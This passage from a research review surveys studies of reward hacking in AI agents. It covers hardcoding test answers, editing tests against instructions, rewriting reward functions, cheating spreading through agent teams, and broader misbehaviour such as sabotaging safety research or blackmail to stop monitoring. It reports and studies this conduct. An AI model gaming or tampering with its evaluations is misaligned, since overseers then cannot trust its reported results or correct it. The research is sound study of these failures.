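*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards solving problems in steps. The training raised the rate of reward hacking by 32 to 170 percent, and the gap within a pair was smaller for stronger models. With increases of this size, a model that had cheated 10 percent of the time would cheat 13 to 27 percent of the time.

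The results conflict less than they seem to, because the gap in SpecBench mostly reflects honest programming failures rather than cheating. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to the share of hidden tests a model failed. A weaker programmer fails more of them even without cheating. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked alone but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share information.

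The clearest exploit in SpecBench came from an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The agent instead stored the expected answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

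The reasoning study measured cheating more directly. In one of its eight settings, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. After reasoning training, reward hacking rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The training had included coding problems, so the larger rise in the coding settings fits the view that agents carry over habits from similar training tasks. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see what the models had done in training, so they could not tell whether the training had rewarded cheating. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability, since the earlier models struggled in the more complicated settings and were sometimes unable to cheat.

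Ability probably doesn't explain most of the difference in how often models cheat. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through much more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek-V3, got slightly more correct results but cheated 23 times as often. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were also about equally good at the standard tasks, but Claude never cheated on them, while o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of cases.

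A researcher who wanted to isolate the effect of ability would have to change it without changing what the agent had learned to do. The nearest test here is Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' experiment, which let the same models reason for longer. All six models cheated more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but the increase was small, and for three of them it was within the margin of error. None of this tests Wang and Huang's conjecture that agents start to degrade their evaluation above some threshold of capability. Testing that would require observing one kind of agent across a wide range of ability.

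### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each can see what the others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such teams, with about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, as in ImpossibleBench, under a rule that forbade cheating.

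Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence defined success for the agents, whereas Roth and colleagues' threats had only made success more valuable.

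From the second round on, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Vaid varied the record in later experiments, so the rows below come from three experiments.

| What the record showed | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Only honest work** | 4 percent |
| **A cheat marked as accepted** | 94 percent |
| **A cheat accepted at first, then reversed after an audit** | 68 percent |
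| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected** | 34 percent |

In the third row, the record also included the cheater's penalty, and most agents still copied the cheat. This is hard to explain by payoffs alone, because an agent that expected the same penalty would have done better to report the faulty test, which the rules allowed.

The record could spread cheating by showing agents how to do it or by suggesting that the team permitted it. Vaid found evidence of both. When single agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who saw nothing. Agents also copied identical code far more often when the record marked it as accepted.

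Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the record did not mark any work as accepted. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Chance decided who had a cheating neighbour only at the start, so the experiments that varied the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

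Unlike raiding in the farm economy, cheating did not become relatively more profitable as it spread, because a cheat passed the faulty test however many others had used it. Its spread looks more like Acemoglu's suggestion that an occupation carries less stigma when it is common. Cheating was also less persistent than it would be in a trap. In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. When Vaid gave networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

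Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they acted early. In one experiment, after a warning in the team's chat that the test was faulty, only 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82 percent did when the record had marked it as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin.

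### Different agents with the same payoffs

Vaid gave the same problems and the same record to models from different developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It evidently understood the problem, so it did not refrain from cheating for lack of ability. Relative payoffs cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Luna behaved differently, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of their training was responsible.

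*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 as part of a study of its production training. Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims. Anthropic then repeated the training with the same opportunity to cheat and an added instruction that cheating was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

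The reward for cheating was the same in both versions, so payoffs cannot explain the different outcomes. Rewarding a model for breaking a rule may make it more inclined to break rules in general, whereas if it has permission to do what is rewarded, it learns only to do that. The fine in Haifa may similarly have changed what being late meant to parents.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from 2024. They scored misbehaviour from 0 to 1 as an average of ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Models trained with permission scored lower, close to those that had never learned to cheat. But according to Jose and Stastny, Golechha, Black and Bloom found no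 measurable benefit from giving permission in their own replication at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before the training began, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model's answers endorsed reward hacking, even when it was challenged, and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had not been given the documents. Developers therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated beliefs to tell what it has internalized.

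Giving a model permission to cheat during training can sometimes weaken its habit of cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a small model entirely on examples of cheating. Adding instructions to cheat during training made the model cheat less when those instructions were later absent, while unrelated instructions worked much less well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time when the training prompt contained an instruction pointing to a loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed it. These models had learned to cheat under a particular instruction, so a similar one might make them cheat again.

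### Altering the evaluation

In these experiments, models mostly cheat by exploiting an evaluation without changing it. There is much less evidence about tampering with the evaluation, and only one of these studies looks at whether training leads agents to rewrite their own reward.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe a 2024 study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a series of exploitable tasks, starting with simple forms of cheating. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to, in less than 1 percent of attempts. Neither further training against the earlier exploits nor training to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

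The low rate is somewhat reassuring, because training reinforces rare behaviour slowly. But the rate came from 2024 models after an artificial sequence of tasks, so it is a poor guide to what current models would do in ordinary training.

Later experiments mostly concern agents that alter a test after their training has ended. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on half of the tasks in one part of ImpossibleBench. The Claude models cheated there mainly by editing the tests, against explicit instructions. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, such as writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. Making the tests read-only was therefore especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not prevent the other methods.

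Thaman counted tampering separately from other kinds of cheating. Tampering was the most common kind for o3, which in some cases changed how the evaluation measured a program's speed. But across all the models, more than half of the cheating consisted of skipping required steps or copying answers that the developers had left accessible. Roth and colleagues found a similar difference in games between two agents. On average, agents read their opponent's secret instructions in 17.5 percent of runs, but tried to manipulate the opponent by inserting text into what it saw in only 3.8 percent. Inserting text is only roughly comparable to tampering, because it is aimed at the opponent rather than the scoring.

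*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied tampering most directly. Atinafu and Cohen asked agents to improve a machine-learning system and left the scoring program where the agents could edit it. The agents tried to alter the scoring in half of the runs. When a protected copy of the program calculated the score instead, no tampering succeeded, but the runs typically took 25 to 31 percent longer.

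The figure of one-half is limited evidence of how readily agents tamper. Atinafu and Cohen used only two models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, both openly available and far weaker than the leading systems. They counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt, even one an agent might have made by mistake. They also set up each model in two ways, and the rate was one-half for both models. One set-up may therefore have produced an edit every time and the other never, in which case the result would reflect the set-ups more than the agents' readiness to tamper.
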